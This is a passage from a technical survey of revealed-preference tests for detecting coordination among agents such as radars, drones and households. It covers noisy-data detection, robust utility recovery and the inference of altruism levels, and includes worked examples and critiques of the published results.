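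The uncoordinated agents in the published simulations, the radars of Snow and colleagues and the drones of Snow and Krishnamurthy, respond at random, so the simulations do not reveal the problem. Only 5 of the 100 simulated radar datasets passed the test, but all 100 would have passed if each radar had maximised its own utility under its own power limit. The 5% pass rate measures how often random behaviour looks rational, which Afriat's test could have measured for each radar separately.

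### Fixed weights and changing weights

The analyst can make the test stricter by requiring the Pareto weights to stay the same. Suppose A wants only the first good, B wants only the second, and the prices of the two goods swap between two days.

| | Day 1, prices 1 and 2 | Day 2, prices 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A takes | 2 of the first good, costing 2 | 4 of the first good, costing 8 |
| B takes | 4 of the second good, costing 8 | 2 of the second good, costing 2 |
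| Total spending | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the other day's total | 8 | 8 |

Someone who buys only one good cannot violate GARP, so A and B each pass Afriat's test, and they pass the efficiency test as a pair. If their utilities are the logarithms of what they consume, weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B produce exactly the first day's choices, and swapping the weights produces the second day's.

No fixed weights can produce these purchases, whatever the utilities. With fixed weights the pair would behave like one person, so its total purchases would satisfy GARP. The actual totals violate GARP because on each day the pair could have bought the other day's total and had 2 left over.

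The difference between fixed and changing weights affects a published theorem. Snow and colleagues in 2022 and Krishnamurthy in the monograph let the weights change over time. Snow and Krishnamurthy state their 2025 theorem with one set of weights for all observations, but they keep the same inequalities and cite the 2022 paper for the proof. A and B satisfy those inequalities even though no fixed weights fit their choices, so the theorem as printed is false for increasing utilities, but it is correct if the weights can change over time.

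The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and make the inequalities stricter. None of the three works gives this version, but it only requires all the agents to have the same $\lambda_t$:

$$u_s^i-u_t^i\;\le\;\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(q_s^i-q_t^i)\qquad\text{for all } s,t \text{ and } i .$$

To see why, multiply each agent's utility by its fixed weight. When the group divides its budget efficiently, a little more money must add the same amount to the weighted sum whoever spends it, and $\lambda_t$ is that amount. In the other direction, suppose the inequalities have a solution, and build each agent's utility from planes as before. Adding the inequalities over the agents shows that no affordable division has a higher total. For A and B the inequalities become

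$$4\lambda_2\le u_2^A-u_1^A\le 2\lambda_1,\qquad 4\lambda_1\le u_1^B-u_2^B\le 2\lambda_2 .$$

The first requires $\lambda_1$ to be at least twice $\lambda_2$, and the second requires the reverse. These requirements would not conflict if each agent had a separate $\lambda$. The stricter test is still a linear program when the analyst sees every response.

Fixed weights have no meaning by themselves, because doubling a drone's utility and halving its weight changes nothing an analyst could observe. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest estimating the weights from the group's response to a new probe and using them to infer which drones lead or have priority. These estimates depend on how the analyst happened to scale the recovered utilities. The analyst can observe A's share of the spending rise from 20% to 80%, but the same would happen if A and B were strangers and A had become richer.

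Economists disagree about which version is more reasonable. Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, calls the assumption that power shifts from one observation to the next "somewhat ad hoc". But fixing the weights means assuming that a group makes one bargain and keeps to it. *Commitment in intertemporal household consumption* tests whether households choose from the plans that were efficient at the outset. Its data favour a model of limited commitment, in which households differ in how they keep to their plans. A test with fixed weights could therefore reject a household that is efficient at each moment but renegotiates.

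Passing the test with fixed weights would not prove coordination either. If A and B were strangers with logarithmic utilities who each had 5 to spend every day, equal fixed weights would always fit their choices.

### Nash play passes too

Deb studies people who care about what others consume, such as neighbours who each want the better car. Deb assumes Nash equilibrium, so each person buys the best basket they can afford, given what the others buy.

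Without limits on how people may care about each other's consumption, almost any data are consistent with Nash play. In an earlier working paper, Deb (2008) found that Nash play requires a person's choices to satisfy GARP only across observations where everyone else does exactly the same thing. Dan, the shopper whose two baskets contradicted each other, could be rational if his neighbour bought something different on the two days, because he might prefer bread with one of the neighbour's baskets and apples with the other. When the analyst measures quantities precisely, the others' choices will rarely repeat, so the data will rarely be able to refute Nash play. If the analyst sees only the group's totals, the data can never refute it.

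Deb therefore considers potential games, in which a single function $V$ changes by the same amount as a person's utility whenever that person alone changes their basket. This limits how the neighbours may care about each other. In Deb's example, they must care equally about status, though one may care much more than the other about restaurant meals. Even with this limit, potential games can explain any two observations that unrestricted games can. The theory becomes testable only when $V$ is also concave.

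Deb proves that the data fit Nash play in a game with a concave, increasing potential exactly when there are numbers $V_t$ and $\lambda_t^i>0$ with

$$V_s-V_t\;\le\;\sum_i\lambda_t^i\,p_t\cdot(q_s^i-q_t^i)\qquad\text{for all } s,t .$$

At an equilibrium, no one can raise $V$ within their own budget, so the slope of $V$ in person $i$'s consumption is $\lambda_t^i p_t$. The inequalities then follow from concavity, as in Afriat's theorem. To prove the converse, Deb builds a potential from planes and uses it as every person's utility. Data that pass this test of non-cooperative play therefore also fit a team with one common goal, as long as each member has a separate budget.

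Every fully observed dataset that passes the efficiency test also passes the test for Nash play based on Deb's inequality. Summing the efficiency inequalities over all the agents gives that inequality, with $V_t$ equal to the sum of the $u_t^i$.

Deb notes the same relation in a market, where people who do not care about each other's consumption play a potential game whose potential is the sum of their utilities. Krishnamurthy presents the efficiency test and the Nash test in adjoining sections, as two ways to identify coordination, but does not connect them. Neither work states the result for the efficiency test, but it follows from the addition above.

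One of Deb's examples shows that the reverse does not hold. The prices are again 1 and 2 on the first day and 2 and 1 on the second.

| | Day 1 basket | Day 2 basket | Spending each day | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 and 6 | 6 and 2 | 14 | 10 |
| Second person | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first person violates GARP, so an analyst who sees these baskets will reject efficiency. For the Nash test, write $\lambda_t$ for the first person's number on day $t$ and $\kappa_t$ for the second's. The conditions are

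$$V_2-V_1\le-4\lambda_1+\kappa_1,\qquad V_1-V_2\le-4\lambda_2+\kappa_2 .$$

The test's conditions hold when both $\lambda$s are 1, both $\kappa$s are 4 and $V_1=V_2$. The data pass because the test allows the first person's preference between the baskets to depend on what the second person has.

In Krishnamurthy's example of malicious agents in a field of sensors, the harmless agents move at random. But fishing boats that each have a favourite spot and ignore one another would respond rationally to the cost of moving, so they could pass the test and look like a malicious group.

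People can fail the Nash test and still be playing Nash, because the test assumes a concave potential. Deb shows that this assumption makes the test stricter, whereas assuming a concave utility does not make the test for a single shopper any stricter. For example, if two people each violate GARP across two observations, a non-concave potential can explain their choices but no concave one can.

### What the test can refute

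The best defence of the efficiency test is that it tests a model, not whether the agents communicate. Snow and Krishnamurthy define coordination as efficiency. If the data fail the test, no increasing utilities for the agents' own shares can explain them, whatever the weights. If the data pass, they are consistent with the model, which can then be used for prediction. Someone who wants to know how a swarm of drones will respond to the next probe may not care whether the drones exchange messages.

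Outside knowledge can strengthen this defence. For example, an analyst may know that a couple has a joint bank account, or that several radars draw on one power supply. Someone or something must then have divided the shared budget, and passing the test means that no other division would have made one member better off without making another worse off.

The mathematics of the coordination test is sound, but the test is equally a test of separate self-interest, so a rejection counts against both models. Even when the analyst knows that the agents share a budget, a pass shows only that each agent spends its part consistently. Whether the agents coordinate or act separately also affects the predictions. Snow and Krishnamurthy predict the group's next response by tracing all the efficient divisions of its limit, including those that give nearly all of it to one drone. Drones with separate limits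 could never produce most of these responses.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

An analyst can separate two explanations only where they predict different behaviour, as they do when demand rotates in the duopoly. Records of each agent's own budget can provide such a case. A spent 2 on day 1 and 8 on day 2, while B spent 8 and then 2. If these amounts were their incomes, A and B need not have coordinated. If each had an income of 5 every day, A must have paid for part of B's purchase on day 1, and B for part of A's on day 2.

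The analyst might suspect a shared budget even without such records if individual spending varies widely over many observations while the total stays the same. But a shared budget doesn't imply a joint decision. One drone might take as much of the limit as it wants and leave the rest to the other, and the pair would still pass the efficiency test.

Another approach is to change the prices one agent faces and watch how the others respond. Suppose A and B each consume a different good, both goods cost 1, and each agent's utility is the square root of the amount it gets. With equal weights and a shared budget of 12, they take 6 each. Then the price of A's good doubles.

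| | A takes | B takes | A's spending | B's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After, with separate budgets of 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After, as an efficient pair with equal weights | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

If A's prices rise and B's stay the same, a self-interested B with its own budget has no reason to change its choice. An efficient pair may move money from A to B, because B's good is now a relatively cheaper way to raise the weighted sum of their utilities. A target could try this on two radars by finding a manoeuvre that affects only one of them. If the other radar responds, and doesn't care directly about what the first one does, the target can reject the hypothesis that they have separate budgets. If it doesn't respond, the result is inconclusive, because an efficient pair with logarithmic utilities and fixed weights would also leave B's amount unchanged.

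A permanent difference in the prices agents face is informative about whether they coordinate if they can pass goods to each other. Suppose apples cost 1 for A and 2 for B, bread costs 2 for A and 1 for B, and each has 9 to spend and wants equal amounts of both. Shopping separately, each gets 3 apples and 3 loaves. If A buys all the apples and B all the bread, each gets 4½ of both. If each agent must use what it buys, the price difference is not enough by itself, because the efficiency inequalities split up as before, with each agent's own prices in its own inequalities.

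Economists also test for coordination using distribution factors. These are variables that affect a household's decisions by changing its members' bargaining power, but don't affect their preferences or what they can afford. One example is how easily each partner could find another. According to *Engel curves of noncooperative households*, efficiency has strong testable implications when the analyst observes at least two such factors. In an efficient couple, the factors can affect purchases only by changing the relative weight of the two partners, so each factor must shift the various purchases in the same proportions. But if the couple shares no goods, two partners who divide a fixed income and then spend it separately will also pass this test, because the factors can affect their purchases only by changing how they divide the income.

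### Evidence from shared goods

Goods that several agents use together separate the explanations more generally, because a self-interested buyer ignores the benefit to the others. Suppose heating costs 4 per unit. When a home has $h$ units, one partner would pay $10-h$ per unit for a little more, and the other would pay $8-h$. If each considers only their own benefit, the first buys 6 units and the second buys none. At that point, the first values extra heating at 4 per unit and the second at 2. Their combined value of 6 exceeds the price, so they are buying too little. An efficient couple would buy 7 units, where their values, 3 and 1, add up to the price.

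Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010), in *Revealed preference analysis of noncooperative household consumption*, turn this difference into a pair of tests. Write $P_t$ for the price of a shared good and $P_t^A$ and $P_t^B$ for what each partner would pay for one more unit. The tests require

$$P_t^A+P_t^B=P_t\quad\text{(efficient)},\qquad \max\{P_t^A,P_t^B\}=P_t\quad\text{(non-cooperative)}.$$

In both tests, each partner must also satisfy GARP when these personal prices replace the market prices of the shared goods. Without shared goods, the two tests are identical, so for households too, the same data are consistent with both efficiency and separate self-interest.

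With shared goods, passing the test for cooperation does not imply passing the test for noncooperation, or vice versa. In one example, a couple shares three goods and on each of three days consumes one unit of a different good and almost nothing of the other two. That day's good costs 7 and the others cost 4 each. Without cooperation, at least one partner must value each day's good at its full price of 7, so over three days one of them must do so at least twice. On each of those two days, this partner could have had the other day's basket for about 4 at their personal prices, which violates GARP.

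An efficient couple can produce the same data. One partner values the first day's good at nearly its full price, the other values the third day's good at nearly its full price, and each values the second day's good at 3.5. Cherchye and colleagues also construct a dataset that passes the non-cooperative test but fails the test for efficiency.

The same method covers a private good that also benefits the other person, as long as only one person consumes it. The analyst then treats it as a shared good. In a swarm, an example might be one drone's sensor readings that also help the others. A self-interested drone would collect too few readings because it would ignore their value to the others, which an efficient group would consider. The method does not cover harmful spillovers, because it assumes that more of a good never makes anyone worse off.

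Cherchye and colleagues applied both tests to 148 couples from the Russian survey in which both partners had jobs. The data covered 21 goods between 1994 and 2003, of which the researchers treated wood fuel, gas and rent as shared. The survey did not record which partner consumed the private goods, so they first divided these goods using the spending habits of single people. For example, single men spent about five times as large a share of their budget on alcohol as single women did, so the researchers assigned five sixths of a couple's alcohol to the man. They then relaxed these assumptions by fixing a progressively smaller part of each person's assumed consumption.

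Overall, the two models fitted about equally well, and for most couples the data could not distinguish between them. With 90% of the assumed consumption fixed, the non-cooperative model explained two more couples than the efficient one, but with 80% fixed the efficient model did better. Each model fitted some couples that the other did not. These few cases depend on the assumed division of the private goods, but the radar and drone tests cannot provide this kind of evidence.

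More specific versions of the non-cooperative model were easier to reject. Fewer couples passed the separate spheres version, which requires each shared good to have a single buyer. The number also fell substantially when Cherchye and colleagues assumed that both partners contributed to the rent. Joint contributions also create a problem for tests based on individual budgets. If both partners pay towards the same shared good, moving income from one to the other may leave the household's purchases unchanged even when they do not cooperate, because each adjusts their contribution. So a couple whose purchases don't depend on who earns the money may or may not be cooperating.

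Cherchye and colleagues also measured the power of their tests against random behaviour. They drew budget shares at random from the 1,184 observed household choices and counted how often each test rejected the result. Power varied greatly between households and was very low for some, but it was similar for the two models. This measures how well each test detects random behaviour, not how well the two tests together can distinguish cooperative couples from non-cooperative ones. To study that distinction, Cherchye and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments on groups, in which researchers can collect information on how the members divide their income and whether they cooperate.

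## Detection and recovery from noisy observations

The tests for coordination described so far treat every recorded choice as exact. Real records contain errors, and even small ones can make a consistent agent fail. Suppose a shopper buys 5 apples and 5 loaves on each of two days. An apple costs 1 and a loaf 1.1 on the first day, and the prices are swapped on the second. If the record shows 4.9 apples and 5.1 loaves on the first day and the reverse on the second, each day's recorded basket costs 0.02 more than the other basket at that day's prices, which violates GARP.

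Snow and Krishnamurthy study drones that share a limit on how precisely the radar can measure them, so noise is unavoidable. They offer a statistical test for coordination under noise and a method for recovering the drones' utilities afterwards.

### The smallest slack

Write $\tilde q_t^i=q_t^i+e_t^i$ for the recorded response of agent $i$ to the probe $p_t$, where $q_t^i$ is the true response and $e_t^i$ the error. For each agent, Snow and Krishnamurthy find the smallest slack $r_i\ge 0$ for which some numbers $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i>0$ satisfy

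$$u_s^i-u_t^i\;\le\;\lambda_t^i\big[\,p_t\cdot(\tilde q_s^i-\tilde q_t^i)+r_i\,\big]\qquad\text{for all } s,t .$$

With no slack, these are Afriat's inequalities. The slack is in units of cost. It is 0.02 for the shopper above and 3 for Dan, who could have saved 3 each day by buying the other day's basket. The slack $R$ of a group is the largest slack among its members.

The inequalities contain the product of two unknowns, the slack and $\lambda_t^i$, so they are not linear. Krishnamurthy points out that they become linear once the slack is fixed. Since the slack is a single number, a computer can try different values of it and solve a linear program for each.

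### Comparing the slack with the noise

Suppose the true responses satisfy the inequalities exactly. Replacing each $q$ by $\tilde q-e$ adds the term $p_t\cdot(e_t^i-e_s^i)$ inside the bracket. A slack equal to the largest of these terms,

$$M=\max_i\,\max_{s\ne t}\;p_t\cdot(e_t^i-e_s^i),$$

is therefore always enough, so $R\le M$ whenever the group is coordinated.

The analyst cannot observe $M$, but can simulate it if they know the distribution of the errors. They draw many sets of errors, calculate $M$ for each, and find the share of simulated values that exceed $R$. If this share is above a chosen threshold $\gamma$, such as 5%, the analyst concludes that the agents coordinate.

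Suppose Dan is a group of one and each recorded quantity has an independent, normally distributed error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, $M$ exceeds Dan's slack of 3 in 1.8% of draws, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis that he has a stable utility. If the standard deviation is 1, $M$ exceeds the slack in 34% of draws, and the analyst does not reject it. The recorded baskets are the same in both cases, so an analyst who overestimates the noise may accept the hypothesis when the data contradict it.

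### Which errors the guarantee limits

The null hypothesis is that the agents coordinate, and the analyst rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that the probability of a Type I error, rejecting coordination when it is present, is at most $\gamma$. Their theorem does not bound the probability of a Type II error, which is finding coordination where there is none. For a radar operator, this means the theorem limits the chance of missing a swarm but not the chance of mistaking unrelated drones for one.

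The detector is called optimal because it minimises the Type I error, but the theorem compares $R$ only with larger values of the slack, up to $M$. An analyst who always announced coordination would make no Type I errors. To limit false findings of coordination, the analyst would have to specify how uncoordinated agents behave, and agents can fail to coordinate in many ways.

*Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, an earlier version of the detector, states that the agents are coordinated if and only if every agent's slack is within its own noise term. Krishnamurthy states the same for a single agent. This is wrong in one direction, because an agent's slack can be within its noise term even when its real purchases are inconsistent. If the record of Dan's first day shows ten apples too many, his slack falls to zero and $M$ is 10, but his real purchases are as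 inconsistent as before. Snow and Krishnamurthy state only the correct direction, which is enough for their guarantee.

False findings of coordination become more common as the noise grows. If every $u_t^i$ is the same and every $\lambda_t^i$ is 1, the slack an agent needs is the largest value of $p_t\cdot(\tilde q_t^i-\tilde q_s^i)$. When the errors are much larger than the responses, this value is approximately the largest noise term, so $R$ is at most about $M$. With a threshold of 5%, an analyst will then find coordination at least about 95% of the time in any group, whether or not its agents coordinate.

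### The detection experiment

Snow and Krishnamurthy simulated three agents with two-dimensional responses to ten random probes. When the agents coordinated, they maximised an equally weighted sum of the utilities $xy$, $x+y$ and $\sqrt{x}\,y$, as in the radar study; otherwise they responded at random. Snow and Krishnamurthy calculated the share from 500 simulated sets of errors and repeated the experiment 300 times.

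The share was 1 for coordinated agents at every noise level in the experiment. It was lower for random agents but rose with the noise, which made false findings more likely at any given threshold.

A constant share of 1 means that the slack was below nearly all the simulated values of $M$. If the 5% limit on missed coordination were tight, the share would have fallen below 0.05 in about one run in twenty. The detector is so conservative about rejecting coordination because $M$ is the largest of 270 noise terms (three agents with 90 ordered pairs of observations each), while the slack depends only on errors that create a contradiction. This also makes it easier for uncoordinated agents to pass.

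Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting $\gamma$ close to 1 when the noise is small, to reduce false findings. But a $\gamma$ of 0.99 guarantees only that the analyst misses coordination at most 99% of the time, so the evidence that misses would be rare comes entirely from the simulation.

In the earlier version of the experiment, which used the same three utilities, the share for coordinated agents instead fell to zero as the noise vanished, a result the paper calls "somewhat counterintuitive". This contradicts the theorem, which implies that the share can be below 0.05 in at most 5% of runs at any noise level. The simulated responses must have slightly violated the inequalities before any noise was added, perhaps because the software stopped before reaching the exact optimum.

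The utilities make this more likely. The definition of a coordinated system requires concave utilities, but $xy$ and $\sqrt{x}\,y$ are not concave, and standard software can stop at the wrong point when it maximises such functions. At the exact optimum, as in the radar study, a single agent gets the whole budget at each observation. In about 80% of runs, the same agent would get it all ten times, and the other two agents' records would contain only noise. Exact responses would still pass the test, but the experiment would provide little evidence about detecting a group whose members divide a budget.

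### Choosing better probes

An analyst who controls the probes can choose them to make false findings rarer. For example, a shopper might pick a random point on the budget line on each of two days. The prices of the two goods swap between the days, and the shopper has just enough money each day to buy the same quantity of both goods.

| Prices of the two goods | Chance that the shopper violates GARP | Largest possible slack, as a share of the budget |
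|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 23% | 9% |
| 1 and 2 | 11% | 50% |
| 1 and 10 | 0.8% | 90% |

If the prices are similar, a random shopper often contradicts himself, but by so little that noise can account for it. If they are very different, the contradictions can be large but almost never happen. The best prices are somewhere in between and depend on the noise.

Krishnamurthy gives a general method for choosing probes for a single agent. The analyst starts with some set of probes and estimates how often inconsistent responses to them would pass the noisy test. The analyst then shifts every component of every probe up or down at random by a small fixed amount, estimates the rate again with these shifts and with the opposite shifts, and adjusts the original probes in the direction that lowers it. Each adjustment needs only two estimates, however many probes there are. The method finds a local optimum,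 so a different starting set may lead to better probes.

The same idea should work for groups, but it improves the test only against the kind of inconsistency the analyst simulates. It cannot detect agents that pursue their own interests separately, because they pass the test whatever the probes are.

### Measures of near-rationality

The detector requires a distribution for the errors. Economists, who rarely have one, often report how close the data come to satisfying GARP. Krishnamurthy describes several such measures, which give these values for Dan:

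| Measure | What it calculates | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks index | Largest share of the observations that satisfy GARP together | 1/2 |
| Afriat index | Largest fraction $e$ such that GARP holds if a rejected basket counts only when it cost at most $e$ times the spending | 2/3 |
| Varian index | The same with a separate fraction for each observation, averaged | 5/6 |
| Minimal cost index | Cost of the comparisons that the analyst must ignore, as a share of total spending | 1/6 |

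Perfectly consistent choices score 1 on the first three measures and 0 on the last. Dan spent 9 each day when the other basket cost 6, two thirds of his spending. The Varian index is higher than the Afriat index because lowering the fraction for only one day removes the contradiction. For the minimal cost index, the analyst ignores one comparison worth 3 out of total spending of 18.

The Afriat index is easy to compute, but computing the other three is NP-hard. The measures also respond differently to the same data. If one entry in a hundred is wildly wrong and the other 99 are consistent, the Houtman–Maks index falls by only 0.01, but the Afriat index can fall a lot. None of the measures gives the probability of the violations under a given amount of noise, so the analyst still has to decide what score is close enough to consistent. Agents that know about any of these tests may change their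 behaviour to distort the result.

### Recovering utilities from noisy data

With noisy data, an analyst can still build each agent's utility from planes, using the numbers $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i$ that go with the smallest slack. Snow and Krishnamurthy call this the classical approach. An unlucky set of errors can make the resulting utility very misleading, even if the estimates are acceptable on average.

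Their alternative protects against the worst case among all probability distributions over datasets within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the recorded dataset $\tilde D$. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one into the other. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, this "ball" of distributions includes one in which the data move by 0.2 for certain and one in which they move by 2 with a probability of 10%.

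Let $\psi$ stand for all the numbers $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i$, and let $r(\psi,D)$ be the slack that a dataset $D$ needs when those numbers are fixed. The robust method solves

$$\min_{\psi}\;\max_{Q\,:\,W(Q,\tilde D)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_{D\sim Q}\big[r(\psi,D)\big],$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance from the recorded data. It looks for utilities that keep the expected slack small even under the least favourable distribution in the ball.

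No computer can check every distribution, but Snow and Krishnamurthy show that the problem is equivalent to

$$\min_{\psi,\,v_1,\,v_2}\; v_1+\varepsilon v_2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad r(\psi,D)\le v_1+v_2\,d(D,\tilde D)\ \text{ for every possible } D .$$

Here $d$ adds up the distances between the recorded responses and those in $D$. There are still infinitely many constraints, one for each possible dataset, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

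1. Solve the problem with the datasets collected so far.
2. Find the dataset that violates the constraint most under this solution.
3. Add it to the collection and repeat until the largest violation is below a tolerance $\delta$.

The guaranteed limit on the number of rounds is too large to be useful in practice. For three agents, five observations and $\delta=0.1$, it is on the order of $10^{33}$. In the simulations, about ten rounds were enough on average.

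Snow and Krishnamurthy tested both approaches on three agents with five observations and the same utilities as in the detection experiment. They ran 100 simulations and found these errors:

| Noise variance | Classical, average | Robust, average | Classical, worst case | Robust, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.96 | 5.16 | 6.48 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 5.10 | 6.53 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 5.97 | 5.17 | 6.51 | 5.74 |
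| 3 | 6.03 | 5.15 | 6.45 | 5.77 |

At a variance of 0.5, the robust method reduces the average error by about 14% and the worst-case error by 11%. But the errors barely change when the variance rises sixfold, so most of the error must come from something other than the amount of noise. The choice of utilities may partly explain this, because no method could recover the utility of an agent that gets none of the budget, however low the noise.

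The errors are Hausdorff distances between the set of efficient responses under the true utilities and the set under the recovered ones. A distance of 6 means that some efficient response in one set is 6 away from the nearest one in the other. Comparing responses is sensible because different utilities can lead to the same predictions. However, the formula weights the utilities equally, so it does not compare the responses at other Pareto weights.

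The errors are also puzzlingly large. For probes drawn as in the simulation, the largest possible distance between two responses that satisfy the budget constraint is about 4.6 on average. An average error near 6 is possible only if the evaluation used unusually small probes or measured something other than what the formula describes. In either case, the table is not evidence that the recovered utilities predict well.

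An earlier simulation in Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, gave more encouraging results. It used the concave utilities $x+y$, $x+y^{1/4}$ and $x^{1/4}+y$, with a noise variance of 1. Compared with the classical method, the robust method roughly halved the worst-case error, from 0.90 to 0.46, but slightly raised the average error, from 0.063 to 0.069. Both average errors were nearly a hundred times smaller than those in the later table.

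It is less clear why the robust method helps. Moving a recorded response changes the slack at a rate that depends only on the probes, not on $\psi$. If the responses had no upper limit, $v_2$ would have to be at least the length of the longest probe whatever the utilities, and $v_1$ would be the slack of the recorded data. The robust problem would then have the same solutions as the classical one. Any improvement must therefore come from the method's limits on the responses and on the numbers in $\psi$, or from which of many equally good solutions the algorithm returns. Comparing the robust and classical methods under the same limits would help separate these explanations.

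### Other ways to handle noise

If an analyst can repeat each probe, averaging the responses reduces the noise. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) studies a single decision-maker who faces the same problem repeatedly, and treats the observations as noisy views of one decision. When the method minimises squared errors, this is equivalent to averaging the observations and then finding all the objectives that would make one decision optimal. If Dan repeated his two days nine times, the standard deviation of the averaged errors would fall from 1 to a third. Noise would then produce a slack of 3 in 0.4% of draws instead of 34%. For a group, though, averaging assumes that the members divide the budget in the same way each time, which would be false if their Pareto weights changed.

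*Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) tests whether couples are efficient and plan consistently over time when their recorded purchases contain errors. It assumes, among other things, that the couples' budgets hold on average. The test statistic was 0.018, far below the 9.49 needed to reject the hypothesis that couples are efficient and consistent. But some inefficient couples may also meet the conditions it tests, so this result is weaker evidence of efficiency than it would be if only efficient couples could meet them.

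Differences in taste between households can also look like noise when an analyst pools their data. *It's complicated* (2026) deals with this by sorting households into types by the preferences their choices reveal. It then tests the hypothesis that people have the same preferences when single as when in a couple, and consistently rejects it in several datasets. This result casts doubt on using single people's spending to divide a couple's purchases between the partners, as Cherchye and colleagues did when they compared cooperative and non-cooperative couples.

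Other recent work assumes a form of coordination and focuses on making recovery reliable. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) assumes that the agents are near a Nash equilibrium. It scores candidate utilities with a loss based on the definition of equilibrium, which is computationally much easier than searching for the utilities whose equilibrium best predicts the data. Like the slack, this loss tolerates small departures from exact optimality, but a low value does not show that the agents were playing an equilibrium.

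Zhang, Krishnamurthy and Jain (2025), in *Inferring Group Intent as a Cooperative Game*, use noisy radar tracks of a group, such as drones that together patrol the edges of a rectangle. They assume that the group plays a cooperative game, described by how much each possible subgroup could achieve, and that this game determines the probabilities of different movements. A neural network infers the game from the tracks. The method can handle complicated patterns of movement that a test based on budgets cannot, but it assumes that the group has a common intent, which the detector was meant to test.

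## Inferring the degree of coordination together with the utilities

An analyst can treat the link between the agents as unknown and infer it from their behaviour, instead of assuming or testing a form of coordination. Early methods of this kind infer the link but need the agents' utilities beforehand. Villin and Dimitrakakis infer the link and the utilities together.

### Teams and driving styles

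Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, infer who is on whose team. They build each candidate explanation from two ways of planning. Agents who plan jointly act as if one controller were maximising the sum of their rewards. An agent who best-responds maximises its own reward and treats the other agents' policies as fixed. The analyst can nest these, for example to describe one agent responding to two others who have teamed up against it. Each explanation starts with a prior probability, which the analyst updates with every observed action:

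$$P(\text{structure}\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{structure})\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{structure}).$$

The experiments used a stag hunt on a grid, with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. Catching a stag took at least two hunters, who shared 20 points. In nine scenes, 37 people rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The algorithm's inferences closely matched the average ratings, and a single move was often enough to reveal a team. The algorithm was usually more confident than the people. In one scene people recognised a team sooner than the algorithm did, perhaps because they expected more cooperation than its uniform prior implied.

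The algorithm knew the rewards, so it had to infer only the team structure. It also compared teams with a rather weak alternative, in which independent hunters responded to partners who do not plan strategically. Selfish hunters would look like a team if each expected the other to come for the stag, because half a stag is worth 10 points and a hare only 1. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation can come from repeated play, reputation or a prosocial disposition, but their model represents all of these as joint planning.

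Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, infer a number instead of a team. They borrow social value orientation from psychology, an angle $\varphi$ that describes how a person weighs their own reward against someone else's:

$$g_1=\cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2 .$$

An egoist has an angle of 0°, a prosocial person 45° and a competitive person −45°. Dividing the formula by $\cos(\varphi_1)$ gives $r_1+\tan(\varphi_1)\,r_2$, so these angles correspond to altruism levels of 0, 1 and −1.

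Schwarting and colleagues first learned the drivers' rewards from recorded driving. For each candidate angle, they then calculated a Nash equilibrium of the driving game and compared the predicted path with the real one. They tested this on 92 merges on an American highway. Compared with a model that ignored interaction, modelling the drivers as egoists in a game reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5%. Using the best fixed angles reduced it by 18%, and re-estimating the angles during the merge reduced it by 25%. Merging drivers appeared more competitive than the others.

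These angles are only as accurate as the learned rewards. If a driver cares twice as much about progress as the model assumes, the inferred altruism level will be half the true one. The gain from re-estimating the angle also suggests that the angle depends partly on the situation, not just on the driver's character. A later paper, *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (2020), also uses altruism weights, but applies them to whether other road users achieve their goals, which requires knowing less about them.

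### Unknown altruism and unknown rewards

Villin and Dimitrakakis infer the rewards together with the altruism levels. In their model, agent $i$'s reward is its intrinsic reward $r_i$ plus its altruism level $\lambda_i$ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. The model includes pure conflict (every level at −1) and full cooperation (every level at $n-1$ in a group of $n$). An agent can affect the others' intrinsic rewards only by changing the state, so altruism would have no effect on behaviour in a single-step game.

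Suppose three colleagues, Eva, Finn and Gus, work in pairs and share a radio. One of the pair chooses music or news, and then both listen. Let $m_i$ be how much more person $i$ values music than news. With a noise parameter $\beta$ of 1, the log-odds that $i$ chooses music when working with $j$ are

$$m_i+\lambda_i m_j .$$

If the analyst sees only Eva and Finn, and each chooses music 88% of the time (log-odds of 2), the analyst has two equations and four unknowns. Eva and Finn could be selfish people who each value music at 2, considerate people ($\lambda=1$) who value it at 1, or spiteful people ($\lambda=-0.5$) who value it at 4.

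Observing all three pairs gives six equations and six unknowns:

| Who chooses | Partner | Share of music | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Finn | 88% | 2 |
| Eva | Gus | 62% | 0.5 |
| Finn | Eva | 88% | 2 |
| Finn | Gus | 88% | 2 |
| Gus | Eva | 12% | −2 |
| Gus | Finn | 5% | −3 |

Eva chooses music less often with Gus than with Finn, so she cannot be selfish. But two complete explanations remain:

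| | Value of music, first explanation | Altruism | Value of music, second explanation | Altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Finn | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Gus | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

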